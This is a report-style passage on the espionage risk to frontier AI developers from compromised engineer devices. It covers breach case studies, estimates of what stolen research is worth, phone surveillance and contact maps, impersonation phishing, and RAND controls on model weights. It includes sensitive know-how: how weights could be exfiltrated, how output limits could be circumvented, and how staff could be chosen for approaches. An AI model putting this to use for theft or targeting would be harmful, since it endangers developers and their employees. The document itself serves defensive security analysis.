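| **Repair** | New credentials and certificates; Mac users update within a month | New secrets in two days; new signing key after eight | Most tokens within days; one customer took four weeks | Key and flaw fixed in days; cause never found |
| **Attackers** | Criminals | Criminals | Unknown | Group tied to China |

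Where the companies published both dates, detection times in the table run from infection to discovery. Microsoft's figure depends on when it believes the infection took place.

### Applying the cases to a frontier AI developer

Criminals and intelligence services want different things from the same device. The criminal group TeamPCP used stolen credentials to infect more software, and within about a day it put 3,800 of GitHub's repositories up for sale for $50,000. The espionage group Storm-0558 apparently waited a year, searched for particular kinds of document and later read the mail of selected people.

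Google has linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a Chinese hacking campaign against Google and other companies that was made public in 2010. According to the Board, that group wanted to know where Google kept the code for its login system and which engineers had written it. An intelligence service that seeks this kind of information would probably take an AI researcher's notes and contacts, which the malware at OpenAI did not collect.

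CircleCI learned of its breach because someone used a customer's stolen token, and Microsoft learned of its own because someone read a customer's mail. A spy who copies an AI developer's research notes doesn't need to use them anywhere an outsider might notice, so the developer would have to rely on its own monitoring rather than on customers' reports. Of these four companies, only GitHub is known to have caught the intrusion itself.

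A finding of "no evidence of misuse" is reassuring only if the logs would probably have shown misuse. Suppose *p* is the chance, before anyone checks, that a thief used the stolen credentials, and *d* is the chance that the logs would show it. If the logs show nothing, the remaining chance of misuse is *p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*). Starting from even odds, that chance falls to about 9% if the logs would catch misuse nine times in ten, but only to about 41% if they would catch it three times in ten.

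OpenAI brought in outside investigators while the evidence was probably still fresh, so its finding of no misuse should carry considerable weight. But the finding covers only the period up to 13 May, and a thief might wait longer before misusing what they stole. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies keep a signing key's access logs while the key is in use and for at least two years afterward, and suggested keeping the most valuable logs for ten years or more. A company that keeps 30 days of logs could not reconstruct a theft like the one Microsoft suspects.

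Early accounts can also be wrong. Microsoft realised soon after September 2023 that its explanation was inaccurate, but took six months to correct it publicly. The US Commerce Department first heard that 21 June 2023 was the date the group entered its mail, but later logs showed it was 6 June. OpenAI and GitHub both made their statements in the first weeks of their investigations, and GitHub promised a fuller report when its investigation was complete.

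The public cases also disproportionately involve breaches that affected outsiders. OpenAI had to ask users to update their apps, GitHub and CircleCI had to ask customers to replace keys, and Microsoft had to warn people whose mail the group had read.

*Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in October that hackers had used stolen credentials to take source code and employees' information from Meta, which also develops AI models. About 99% of the stolen data was business data, including code for some products, according to InternetUA's *Хакери викрали код Meta та дані 1500 людей через GitHub* (2026). Meta notified about 1,500 people whose personal details were in the repositories by mistake. If the hackers had taken only code, Meta might never have made the theft public. The credentials belonged to one employee, but the reports do not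 explain how the hackers got them, so this may or may not be a fifth case of a compromised device.

In all four attacks, the attackers used malware on machines that their owners kept using. None of the attacks depended on travel or physical access to the device. The cases are therefore a better guide to what a foreign service could obtain from a laptop it has infected than from a locked, encrypted laptop it has copied.

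A state may not need an engineer's device to get an AI developer's code. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude. The researchers say they reached OpenAI's internal code repository before reporting the flaws, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers breach OpenAI* (2026). Where such a remote route is open, a traveller's laptop adds less to what a state can already get.

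## What are stolen code and research notes worth to a state?

A state that trains its own AI models, or backs companies that do, could use stolen research to get more out of every chip it has. The gain depends on how far ahead the victim is, how much of the research behind that lead one device exposes, and how soon the state would have learned the same things anyway. The $50,000 that criminals asked for GitHub's stolen code is a poor guide to what an AI developer's code would be worth to a state, because the sellers wanted quick money.

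### What makes an idea worth stealing

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have made the fullest public attempt to work out what makes an insight valuable and what puts it at risk. RAND published their report on 20 July 2026, but much of the expert input dates from a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty specialists in security and AI research took part, ten in person and ten in their own time. The team also held follow-up interviews, searched the literature and asked attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for comments.

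The experts rated how feasible each way of stealing insights is for each class of attacker, and how well defences would work. They did not rate what the insights are worth, so the team based its conclusions about value on its own reasoning and published research.

The team sorts insights by whether they apply during training, after the main training run (post-training), or when the finished model is running (inference). Training insights include rules for dividing a budget between a bigger model and more training data. The best-known post-training insight is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's preferences between answers to teach a model to follow instructions.

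Four properties affect how exposed an insight is:

- **Size.** One person can memorise a tuning trick, but a complete training pipeline is much harder to carry off.
- **Access.** Some techniques stay within a small team. Others are useless until many engineers know them, and each of those engineers is another possible source.
- **Medium.** The same insight often exists in several forms at once, such as code, slides for executives and someone's memory.
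- **Observability.** Outsiders can partly infer some insights from a product's behaviour, while a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

A stolen laptop's value to a state depends mostly on whether its contents can be learned from outside the company. If a state can work out a technique by using the public product, the laptop adds only detail. The laptop is most useful for what the public product doesn't reveal, such as training settings and unreleased results.

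An insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily it carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays useful before something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it, which may take weeks or years. RAND found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend, so a company can't assume that its best ideas are also the largest and therefore the hardest to steal.

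### Why an idea can outlast a model

Stolen weights are useful immediately, without further research, while a stolen insight is useful only once the state builds it into a model. The insight can then improve every model the state trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage" and think it makes some insights more valuable than any single model.

RLHF is an example of how valuable stolen research can be. A rival that had learned the core technique before its publication would have had no model to deploy, but it could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more usable, and the benefit would have compounded from one generation to the next.

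The argument works best for broad techniques that stay useful for years. A trick that suits only one company's chips, or that a better method replaces within the year, is of little lasting use to a thief. An engineer's laptop probably holds many more of these narrow tricks than successors to RLHF.

RAND does not try to quantify the impact of stealing particular insights, and leaves companies to decide which ones deserve protection. That is reasonable for a general framework, but a security team deciding how much to spend on securing laptops needs at least a rough estimate of that impact.

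### A price for one laptop

Researchers measure algorithmic progress in effective compute. Compute is the processing power used to train a model, and a method that reaches the same performance with half the compute doubles the developer's effective compute. If better algorithms multiply effective compute by *g* each year, a developer whose methods are *m* months ahead of a rival's gets *g*^(*m*/12) times as much effective compute from the same chips.

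The example below uses five assumptions:

- Algorithms improve effective compute threefold a year.
- The state, or the company it backs, will spend $5 billion on training compute while the stolen material is still secret.
- The victim's methods are six months ahead.
- One device exposes a tenth of that lead.
- The recipient can use half of what it gets.

The theft is then worth 6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.3 months of progress. Since 3^(0.3/12) is about 1.028, the recipient's compute goes 2.8% further, and buying the same improvement as extra compute would cost roughly $140 million. The whole six-month lead would make the compute go 73% further, since 3^(6/12) is about 1.73, and would be worth about $3.7 billion.

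This estimate depends on how much the recipient spends on training compute. The same laptop would be worth about $14 million to a state that spends $500 million on training, and nothing directly to one that trains no models.

Some evidence supports the six-month lead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Part of that gap exists because Chinese developers have fewer chips, so the American lead in ideas alone may be shorter. The other assumptions are illustrative, and the tenth and the half are guesses.

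The result depends heavily on those guesses. For small gains, the value is close to the recipient's spending multiplied by ln(*g*) × *m*/12, so doubling the share of the lead on the device roughly doubles the value. A junior engineer's laptop that exposed 1% of the lead would be worth about $14 million, while a senior researcher's login that opened half of it would be worth about $740 million. A company can therefore greatly reduce the value of a compromised device by tightening its permissions.

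A 2.8% gain is also small compared with the field's rate of progress. RAND puts annual gains at threefold for algorithms and fivefold for training compute, or fifteenfold combined. At that pace, the leading developers gain 2.8% in about four days.

### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compiled the results of more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard text-prediction tests. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly five to 14 months), which means it fell by a factor of 2.8 a year, with a range of about 1.8 to 5.3. The study covers only the main training run, so it leaves out the post-training methods behind today's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

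Several later estimates are close to the original. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5× a year, including post-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about 3× from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which uses the prices of running open models.

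Other estimates are much higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines scores from 38 tests into one scale and estimates about 6× a year, with a range of 1× to 50×. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) gives a best guess of 10× once post-training is included, and an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2× and 50×. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates 16× to 60× for models released between 2023 and 2025.

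The most recent estimate is lower again. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates in October and got about 2.5× a year, with a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. He focuses mostly on the compute needed to run models, so his figure and MIRI's measure slightly different things.

| Yearly rate | Source | The example laptop | The whole six-month lead |
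|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | Tadepalli | $120 million | $2.9 billion |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024, rounded | $140 million | $3.7 billion |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | $230 million | $7.2 billion |
| 10× | Ho, best guess | $300 million | $11 billion |
| 60× | MIRI, upper figure | $540 million | $34 billion |

Raising the rate from 3× to 60× increases the laptop's value only about fourfold, because the value depends on the logarithm of the rate. For one device, the dispute over the rate therefore matters less than the guess about what the device exposes, though it matters far more for a theft of the whole lead.

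The rate could also be too high. Ho, who worked on the 2024 study, considers a criticism by the researcher Parker Whitfill potentially devastating. The study assumed that every developer has equally good methods at any given time, which is false, and correcting for this could cut the rate to as little as a ninth. At that rate, the laptop would be worth about $15 million.

### Would the ideas have spread anyway?

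A stolen idea helps only until the thief would have had it anyway. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) think this happens quickly. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, they compared the best closed models with the best open ones, whose developers publish the weights. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model. In the current period of competition over agents, an open model passed Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and another passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six.

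Ideas can spread through published papers, gossip and staff who change employers. Rivals can also reconstruct a method once they know it works. Ho (2026), in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, points out that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months with limited public information. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, assumes more generally that the cost of reproducing an AI capability tends to fall after somebody has demonstrated it.

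If the recipient spends on training at a steady rate, a shorter lead reduces the value of a theft in two ways. If the lead lasts three months instead of six, the device exposes half as much progress, and the recipient spends half as much on training before it would have learned the ideas anyway. The value then falls from $140 million to about $35 million.

The catch-up times do not show that secrets are nearly worthless, though. They measure how long followers took to match a particular model, and the leaders kept improving in the meantime. Cloutier and colleagues also note that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work, and they still prefer Anthropic's Fable 5 to an open model that beat it on their tests. Some of the catching up came from distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, which can copy abilities without revealing how the developer produced them.

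These time gaps also include the effects of any theft that has already succeeded. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee in April that Chinese AI scientists are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to credit their progress to theft alone. She also warned that American companies' algorithmic secrets are vulnerable to hackers and insiders. Nobody outside the companies and governments involved can tell how long a seven-month gap would have been without theft.

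Some research gains are so cheap to rediscover that stealing them is worth little. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour, so a 2.8% gain would cost about $7,000. A company with $5 billion to spend on compute will look for gains that cheap itself, so an intelligence service that steals one for the company saves it almost nothing.

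Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, by University of Chicago researchers, found that the largest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A thief who learns the result of such a test gets something that would have been expensive to find independently. An engineer's notes on the results of large training runs are therefore probably worth more than a collection of small improvements.

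The cost of hiring researchers also limits what a state would pay for stolen code and notes. Ho estimates that a junior research scientist at OpenAI or Anthropic earns about $350,000 a year. A state-backed company could offer several of them ten times as much and still spend far less than $140 million. But researchers can refuse, and those who accept bring only what they remember. A laptop holds exact settings and results, and the victim may never learn that anyone has them.

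### The chips and people a thief needs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a state without the chips, data or engineers to follow a stolen training recipe could still sell it, pass it on, or use it to close one specific gap.

The price formula assumes that an idea saves the same percentage of compute at any scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that this is often untrue. They trained small models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much compute each one saved. Most changes cut compute by less than a factor of two, and the saving did not depend on scale.

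The big exception was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer used in today's language models. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a low performance target and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this switch and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data together account for 88% of the gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

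If that is right, the threefold rate overstates what a thief can steal. Much of the measured progress came from applying more compute to ideas that are already public and can be learned without theft. A recipient with few chips would also get less from a new idea of this kind than the developer it was stolen from. However, the experiments used very small models, and the team extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute to reach the scale of large training runs. Ho regards the result as suggestive.

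Stolen improvements also overlap with ones the recipient already has. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the changes they had tested, the total gain was 7.9×, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7×. A competent developer that adds a stolen trick to its own methods should expect a smaller gain than the one recorded in the victim's notes.

Ho thinks better data may explain much of the rest of the measured progress. Notes and code could describe how a company selects or generates its training data, but the data is usually far too large for a laptop, so the recipient would have to rebuild it. Ho says OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data.

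China has skilled researchers but fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. At the threefold rate, stealing a complete six-month lead would shrink a tenfold compute gap to 5.8-fold, and stealing the contents of the example laptop would shrink it to 9.7-fold. Closing the gap would take about 25 months' worth of better methods. Ho doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the compute, partly because a new training run may take three months, during which the leaders move further ahead.

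A recipient with little compute would benefit most from post-training and inference insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that these are relatively cheap to apply and can improve models that anyone may download. A small team could use a stolen fine-tuning method within days but would gain little from a new design for very large training runs.

### A complete repository or a one-line note

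Stolen code contains the many small settings that make a method work, so a state with weak engineers would probably prefer it to research notes. But a training pipeline depends on the company's own clusters and internal tools, and adapting tens of thousands of lines of code to other machines takes time.

A research note might be one sentence recording that a method worked at full scale. To a recipient that already has a good pipeline, this could be worth more than the code, because AI companies use most of their compute on experiments. DeepSeek, for example, put the compute for the final training run of its V3 model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Analysts have estimated its total hardware spending at well over $500 million, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. That hardware does more than research, so the comparison is loose, but the final run is clearly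 a small part of the cost.

Suppose a state-backed company has ten equally promising ideas, only one of which works, and testing each at full scale costs $10 million. Testing them one at a time until one works would take 5.5 tests on average and cost $55 million. With a stolen research note that identifies the right idea, the company would need only one confirming test, saving $45 million. If it would otherwise have tested all ten at once to save time, the note would save $90 million.

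A note that one idea failed is worth much less. It leaves nine candidates and cuts the average search from 5.5 tests to five, saving $5 million. A full list of the nine failures would identify the idea that works, so a researcher's complete log of failed experiments could be worth as much as the successful design.

Notes are less reliable than code. They often record provisional results, and a method that worked on the victim's models may not work on the recipient's, especially at a different scale. Notes also lose value once the victim releases a product that reveals the same findings. Several companies built reasoning models within months of seeing OpenAI's, so a stolen note showing that the approach worked would have been worth far more before the launch.

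## What does a phone add?

Few people write code on a phone, so it holds less of an engineer's work than a laptop does, but it holds more about their personal life. A state that compromised the phone would mostly learn about people, including what colleagues tell each other, when they meet, and how an outsider might approach them.

### Messages, movements and speech

Company chat and mail usually open on both the phone and the laptop, so an intruder on either device can read them. The phone adds private channels, such as the Signal or WhatsApp groups where colleagues who know each other well often talk about work. The employer doesn't run these groups, so after a breach it can neither search them nor shut an intruder out. Encryption protects a message on its way between phones, but the phone that displays it has to decrypt it. iVerify (2025), a company that sells phone security, points out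 that an attacker who controls the device can read every conversation on it, in any app.

The calendar shows the titles, times and attendees of meetings, often weeks ahead. If a weekly meeting is named after an unreleased model, the entry alone reveals that the project exists and who works on it. Location history shows where the engineer lives, which offices they visit and when they travel.

A phone also has a microphone, which an intruder with full control may be able to switch on. This would hardly help anyone steal model weights, which contain billions of numbers, too many to read aloud, but it could expose research ideas. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so an hour's meeting comes to about 9,000 words, and a short insight takes less than a minute to say. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat audio and visual surveillance as high-priority routes to insights, but as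 only one step in the much more complicated operation of stealing weights.

The recorder that Alfozan allegedly hid at OpenAI could have captured conversations in only one room, whereas a compromised phone could record wherever its owner takes it. A company can keep phones out of sensitive meetings, but a compromised one could still record attendees discussing those meetings over dinner afterwards.

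### The phone's part in logging in

Many companies use the phone as the second factor in logins. An intruder who has the password and controls the phone may be able to approve the prompt or read the code, so a compromised laptop and phone together can give access to more than the two would separately. A login key bound to the phone's security chip limits this risk.

The phone also holds its own session tokens for mail and chat. But engineers rarely use a phone to reach a research cluster or download a repository, so a phone alone probably yields much less code than a laptop.

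### Contact maps

A contact map is a record of who works with whom, on what, and how closely. An intruder can assemble one from separate sources on a phone. The address book supplies names, the calendar shows who meets about which subject, and the number and timing of messages suggest how close two people are. Group chats add possible relationships between other people. A 12-person chat contains 66 pairs of people who may know each other (12 × 11 / 2), and only 11 include the phone's owner.

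An intelligence service could use the contact map to work out who knows what. RAND's central principle for protecting insights is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that few people have all of it, and the divisions become stricter at each security level from two to five. A spy who wants a particular technique then has to find someone who knows it, and the map shortens the search. The hackers behind Operation Aurora were also interested in particular engineers at Google.

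The same map and the messages show who might be open to an approach. Messages can reveal debts, a quarrel with a manager or a search for a new job. RAND's list of human routes to insights includes bribes, extortion, seduction, drawing secrets out of people in conversation, and exploiting former employees. All of these start with choosing a person. Former employees are easy to overlook because the company has closed their accounts, but their old colleagues often still have them in their contacts and group chats.

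A contact map also shows whose name on a message would get a reply.

A developer can't cancel a stolen contact map as it can a stolen token, and the map stays accurate until people change teams or jobs. The most useful response is probably to warn the people on it, who may include friends at rival companies, but this is awkward for a developer that would rather keep the breach quiet.

Some of this information is public. Research papers list their authors, conference programmes list speakers, and many engineers name their employer on networking sites. A state can build a rough map from these without touching a device. The phone adds current, private information, such as this month's project, the colleague the engineer trusts most, and which colleague is about to leave.

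### Why RAND's experts put people first

Participants in RAND's workshop "consistently emphasized" human intelligence, gathering secrets through people, as the highest-priority threat to insights. They also rated human routes highly feasible for attackers at every level of RAND's scale.

The 20 experts shared this emphasis, but RAND did not publish it as a numbered ranking based on how often each kind of theft happens. Much of the experts' concern was also about employees accidentally revealing information in casual conversation, at social events or in conference talks, where a listener needs no phone data to learn it.

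Still, when a spy does deliberately approach the engineer's colleagues, data from the engineer's phone could make every approach better informed, possibly for months.

### TA419: impersonation without a compromised phone

In *Hallucinating Credibility* (1 October 2026), the security firm Proofpoint described a China-aligned hacking group it calls TA419. The group built its attacks on professional relationships, and nothing in the published accounts suggests it got into anyone's phone first.

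*China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that TA419 had been trying since at least April 2025 to steal logins from staff at think tanks, defence contractors, universities and law firms in the US and Japan. In February 2026 it emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank in the name of a senior Anthropic employee. *Chinese hackers impersonate leading AI figures to harvest credentials* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the email asked for feedback on the military integration of Claude. From 8 July the group posed as Lynne Parker, who used to be a senior official in the White House's science and technology office. It later posed as Heidi Crebo-Rediker, an economist and foreign policy expert.

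The first emails were harmless invitations to join an "AI Policy Advisory Committee" that did not exist, or to help with a Senate committee's report on AI export controls. Anyone who replied received a link to a fake sign-in page. The page immediately relayed the login to Microsoft's real service, so the password and the one-time code both worked, and the group could keep the session token Microsoft issued. The group's software also selected the option to stay signed in, which made the stolen session last longer.

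Fewer than 10 people at a handful of organisations received these approaches, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). They worked on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy, so they were policy specialists, not engineers. Proofpoint thinks the choice of targets suggests "an intelligence interest in US policymaking rather than technology theft alone".

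One target was Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a centre on media, technology and democracy at the University of Pennsylvania. He received an invitation that appeared to come from Parker, thought it "felt slightly, nebulously off", and learned it was fake by checking with others in the field. Parker knew of one other person who had received such a message.

Proofpoint attributes the campaign to a Chinese group because of its malware, its servers and its targets, which match the priorities of Chinese intelligence. China has long denied carrying out cyberespionage. It isn't clear whether the group stole any accounts in this campaign. InternetUA's *Шпигуни під маскою Anthropic* (2026) reports that specialists had found no confirmed break-in. Reports differ on the method. Stan's *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (2026) mentions files carrying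 malware, while Mascellino and Woollacott describe only the theft of logins.

TA419 needed no private data because it relied on relationships that anyone could look up or guess. An AI policy analyst is likely to answer Lynne Parker because of the posts she has held. In the summer of 2025, another China-aligned group, TA415, similarly posed as John Moolenaar, the chair of a US House committee on competition with China. Proofpoint regularly sees state-aligned hackers impersonate prominent people.

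An older attack also started with an email to a few people. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reports that in May 2024 a Chinese-speaking group sent an AI-themed email to fewer than 10 people tied to one leading American AI organisation, aiming to install malware on their devices.

A contact map would make such approaches harder to spot. Engler became suspicious because something about the message seemed wrong, and a message that mentioned last week's meeting and a shared project would raise less suspicion. A message from the colleague's real account would be even harder to spot. Proofpoint advises people to verify unexpected approaches through a separate channel. That should still work against a better-informed impostor unless the impostor also controls that channel, which is a particular concern when a phone is compromised.

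### Has phone spyware reached AI company staff?

Some governments buy spyware that can take over a phone without its owner tapping anything, an attack known as zero-click. Apple has warned suspected targets since 2021 and regards these warnings as high-confidence alerts. They often go to journalists, activists, politicians and diplomats, according to SC Media's *Apple warns users of mercenary spyware attacks on iPhones* (2026).

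The main public evidence about AI companies is iVerify's report of June 2025. The firm had examined data from nearly 50,000 phones and noticed extremely rare crashes in the iPhone's messaging software. The affected phones belonged to people connected with political campaigns, media organisations, AI companies and governments in the US and the European Union. iVerify believed someone had targeted six phones, and it saw "clear signs of successful exploitation" on two of them. It thought circumstantial evidence could point to China but did not make a firm attribution.

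The firm's technical report, *What's in a (Nick)name*, is more cautious. It gives "moderate confidence" that an attacker compromised at least one phone, and concedes that there is no "smoking gun". Its two best pieces of evidence are these:

- A senior EU official received one of Apple's warnings about 30 days after the crash on their phone.
- On another phone, folders for message attachments changed and emptied about 20 seconds after a crash, and something similar happened around 80 days later. Confirmed spyware has cleaned up after itself in this way, but iVerify accepts that the owner might simply have deleted messages in bulk.

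Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, said the company "strongly disagree[d]" that anyone had attacked its users and attributed the crashes to a conventional software bug that it had since fixed, according to SecurityWeek's *iMessage Zero-Click Attacks Suspected in Targeting of High-Value Individuals*.

A good deal of iVerify's case rests on the crashes appearing only on the phones of people a state might want to spy on. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of the sample such people made up. If they owned half the phones and the crashes were random, the chance that all six would fall on their phones is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If they owned nine in ten, it is about 53%. Firms that buy phone security tend to have a reason to, so the true share could be high. iVerify also defined the category loosely, counting people whose business was of particular interest to the Chinese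 Communist Party, which would cover almost anyone at an American AI company.

Outside opinion doesn't settle the dispute. NowSecure, which also sells phone security, found iVerify's analysis credible, while CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, set out both positions in a news summary. The summary also covers a much stronger case, in which Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, confirmed forensically that someone had used Paragon's Graphite spyware against the Italian journalist Ciro Pellegrino. In *Targeting Democracy* (2026), Citizen Lab found "with high confidence" that someone had hacked Vladan Đokić, rector of the University of Belgrade, with Pegasus spyware.

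iVerify's evidence that someone attacked at least one of the six phones is moderate at best. Its evidence of an attack on AI company staff is weak, because the firm does not say how many of the six people worked at AI companies or whether either of the two most suspicious phones was theirs.

Spyware may be spreading beyond its traditional targets to ordinary people. *Spyware attacks trend toward hitting just about anyone* (Starks, 2026) describes a newer iVerify report as adding to the evidence for this trend. *Apple warns users in 99 countries of mercenary spyware* (Smalley, 2026) covers Apple's latest round of warnings and identifies two recipients, a reporter and a documentary filmmaker. The reporter, Ragıp Soylu, called his warning a "badge of honour". An AI engineer would have less reason to make a warning public, so public cases probably undercount AI staff.

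## Can model weights be stolen through an engineer's device?

An attacker could steal model weights through an engineer's device if the device holds a copy or if the engineer's access leads to servers that do. The first should be rare, because a careful developer never puts the weights on a laptop. The second depends on the engineer's job and on the security controls between a login and the weights. An attacker could copy code, notes and contacts from a laptop without anyone noticing, but the weights of a leading model run to terabytes, which makes their theft harder to hide.

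### Keeping weights off laptops

RAND (2024) interviewed about 30 specialists, including security staff from frontier AI companies, and described a benchmark for each of its five security levels. A level-one company only has to keep weights inside the organisation and encrypt them as best it can. From level two up, a company stores weights only on servers, never on local devices such as laptops. This is an early step, since level two is meant only to stop most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers working alone or in groups. RAND's experts largely agreed on what belongs at that level.

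The rule matters because nothing physical keeps weights off a laptop. A two-terabyte file would fit on an expensive one.

If an engineer's laptop has no weights on its disk, a border officer who copies it or a thief who takes it from a hotel room can't get them from it, no matter how much time or decryption skill they have. Anyone who wants the weights has to request them from the servers while a credential still works, and the developer can record, slow down or refuse that request.

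Prevention matters more for weights than for most assets because nobody can recall them once they leak. RAND counts at least one leak of a leading model's weights, and perhaps two, citing press reports about Meta and Mistral. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring or restrictions. The weights also reveal some of the methods behind the model, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

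The rule has to cover every copy, because researchers duplicate models for experiments and one forgotten duplicate on a poorly guarded machine can undo the protection of the rest. At level two, a company either blocks unauthorised copies or regularly searches its network for them. At level three, it keeps the weights in a few central places and staff can't create more. RAND treats this centralisation as a prerequisite for many other controls.

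Small experimental models are an exception. RAND's benchmarks leave out research on them, and a model with eight billion parameters is only about eight gigabytes, so an engineer might well keep one on a laptop. It would be far less capable than the company's best model, but it could contain a new, unpublished method.

### How long a copy would take

As an illustration, a model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has 2 terabytes of weights. A 50-megabit-per-second connection, which a decent hotel might offer, carries 6.25 megabytes a second, so copying the weights would take 320,000 seconds, or about 3.7 days. If the developer lets only one gigabyte a day leave its systems, the same copy would take 2,000 days, or about 5.5 years.

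A 500-word page of research notes is about 3 kilobytes. It transfers in under a second either way, and a gigabyte a day is enough for more than 300,000 such pages.

| What the thief copies | Size | 50-megabit link | Limit of 1 GB a day | Limit of 1% of the weights' size a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 2 TB | 3.7 days | 5.5 years | 100 years |
| All the weights, at half a byte each | 1 TB | 1.9 days | 2.7 years | 50 years |
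| A quarter of those reduced weights | 250 GB | 11 hours | 8 months | 12.5 years |
| One page of notes | 3 KB | Under a second | Under a second | 5 seconds |

The second and third rows reflect two warnings from RAND. Models still perform decently when each weight is stored in only four bits, or half a byte. Many models also use a "mixture of experts" design, in which different parts handle different inputs, so even a quarter of the weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. RAND advises developers to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

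A defender may have much less time than the speed of the hotel connection suggests. An intruder who has used the laptop to take control of a server can send the weights out without passing them through the laptop, and 2 terabytes takes about 27 minutes over a 10-gigabit data-centre link. A limit on transfers therefore has to apply at the edge of the systems that hold the weights.

The last column of the table comes from RAND's level three. For researchers who need to run their own code next to the weights, RAND suggests a server that returns results slowly enough to keep total output below, for example, 1% of the weights' size each year. It also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with at most 50 accounts.

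These two suggestions don't fit together for a model of this size. Fifty researchers using their full quotas would take out 600 gigabytes a year, which is 30% of the weights. Copying the 250 gigabytes in the third row would take an intruder about 21 years with one researcher's account and five months with all 50. A developer that relies on personal quotas also needs a cap on the total across all researchers.

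At level four, RAND wants hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, to limit how much data can leave the protected system, so that an intruder who controls the software can't raise the limit. The limit covers every connection out of the system, and RAND's example is 5% of the weights' size a year.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting outbound data. Some thought it an extremely useful tool that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Some of the disruption would come from how little data could be sent. For the example model, a limit of 5% of the weights a year would allow 100 gigabytes, or about one page of text a second. A data centre that serves a popular chatbot sends out far more than that, so limits this tight suit a research cluster much better than a public product.

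The size of model weights helps protect them, but smaller secrets lack that protection. A limit on outgoing data that would make the weights take a century to transfer would still let out a sentence describing which training method worked, and that sentence could be more valuable than the model to some recipients.

### Between a login and the weights

An engineer's account may well have access to the cluster that stores the weights. RAND designed security level three largely to stop dishonest employees, and it notes that the same measures work against someone who has taken over an employee's device. Such an intruder has the employee's permissions, so they should face the same barriers.

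The most useful barrier is software that lets people work with a model without reading its weights. An engineer who wants to test a model needs its answers, and one who wants to train it further needs the results of certain calculations. RAND recommends that staff do both through software that returns only those results. The security team would first certify that the software is hard to misuse. But popular tools for debugging, and for studying how a model works internally, need full access to the weights, so researchers would have to give them up or use them somewhere else.

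Engineers could instead work with the weights on an isolated network, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave. They could use the weights freely there, and a compromised laptop elsewhere could not reach them because the network has no outside connection. RAND considers this approach promising for the most flexible work but expensive and hard to expand.

RAND would also cut down the number of people with access:

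- 100 people may run their own code next to the weights under an output limit.
- 50 may use the isolated network.
- 20 may make copies of the weights.

None of them has permanent access, so an intruder who captures a device on an ordinary day may find no open permission to use.

Monitoring is meant to catch whatever gets past these barriers. Staff review samples of the traffic, and software flags unusual volumes or long connections. Low limits on transfer speed give the security team more time to react. RAND also suggests planting fake weights on a server no employee should use, so that any access sets off an alarm, although many of its experts thought such traps ineffective.

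### The engineer who runs the cluster

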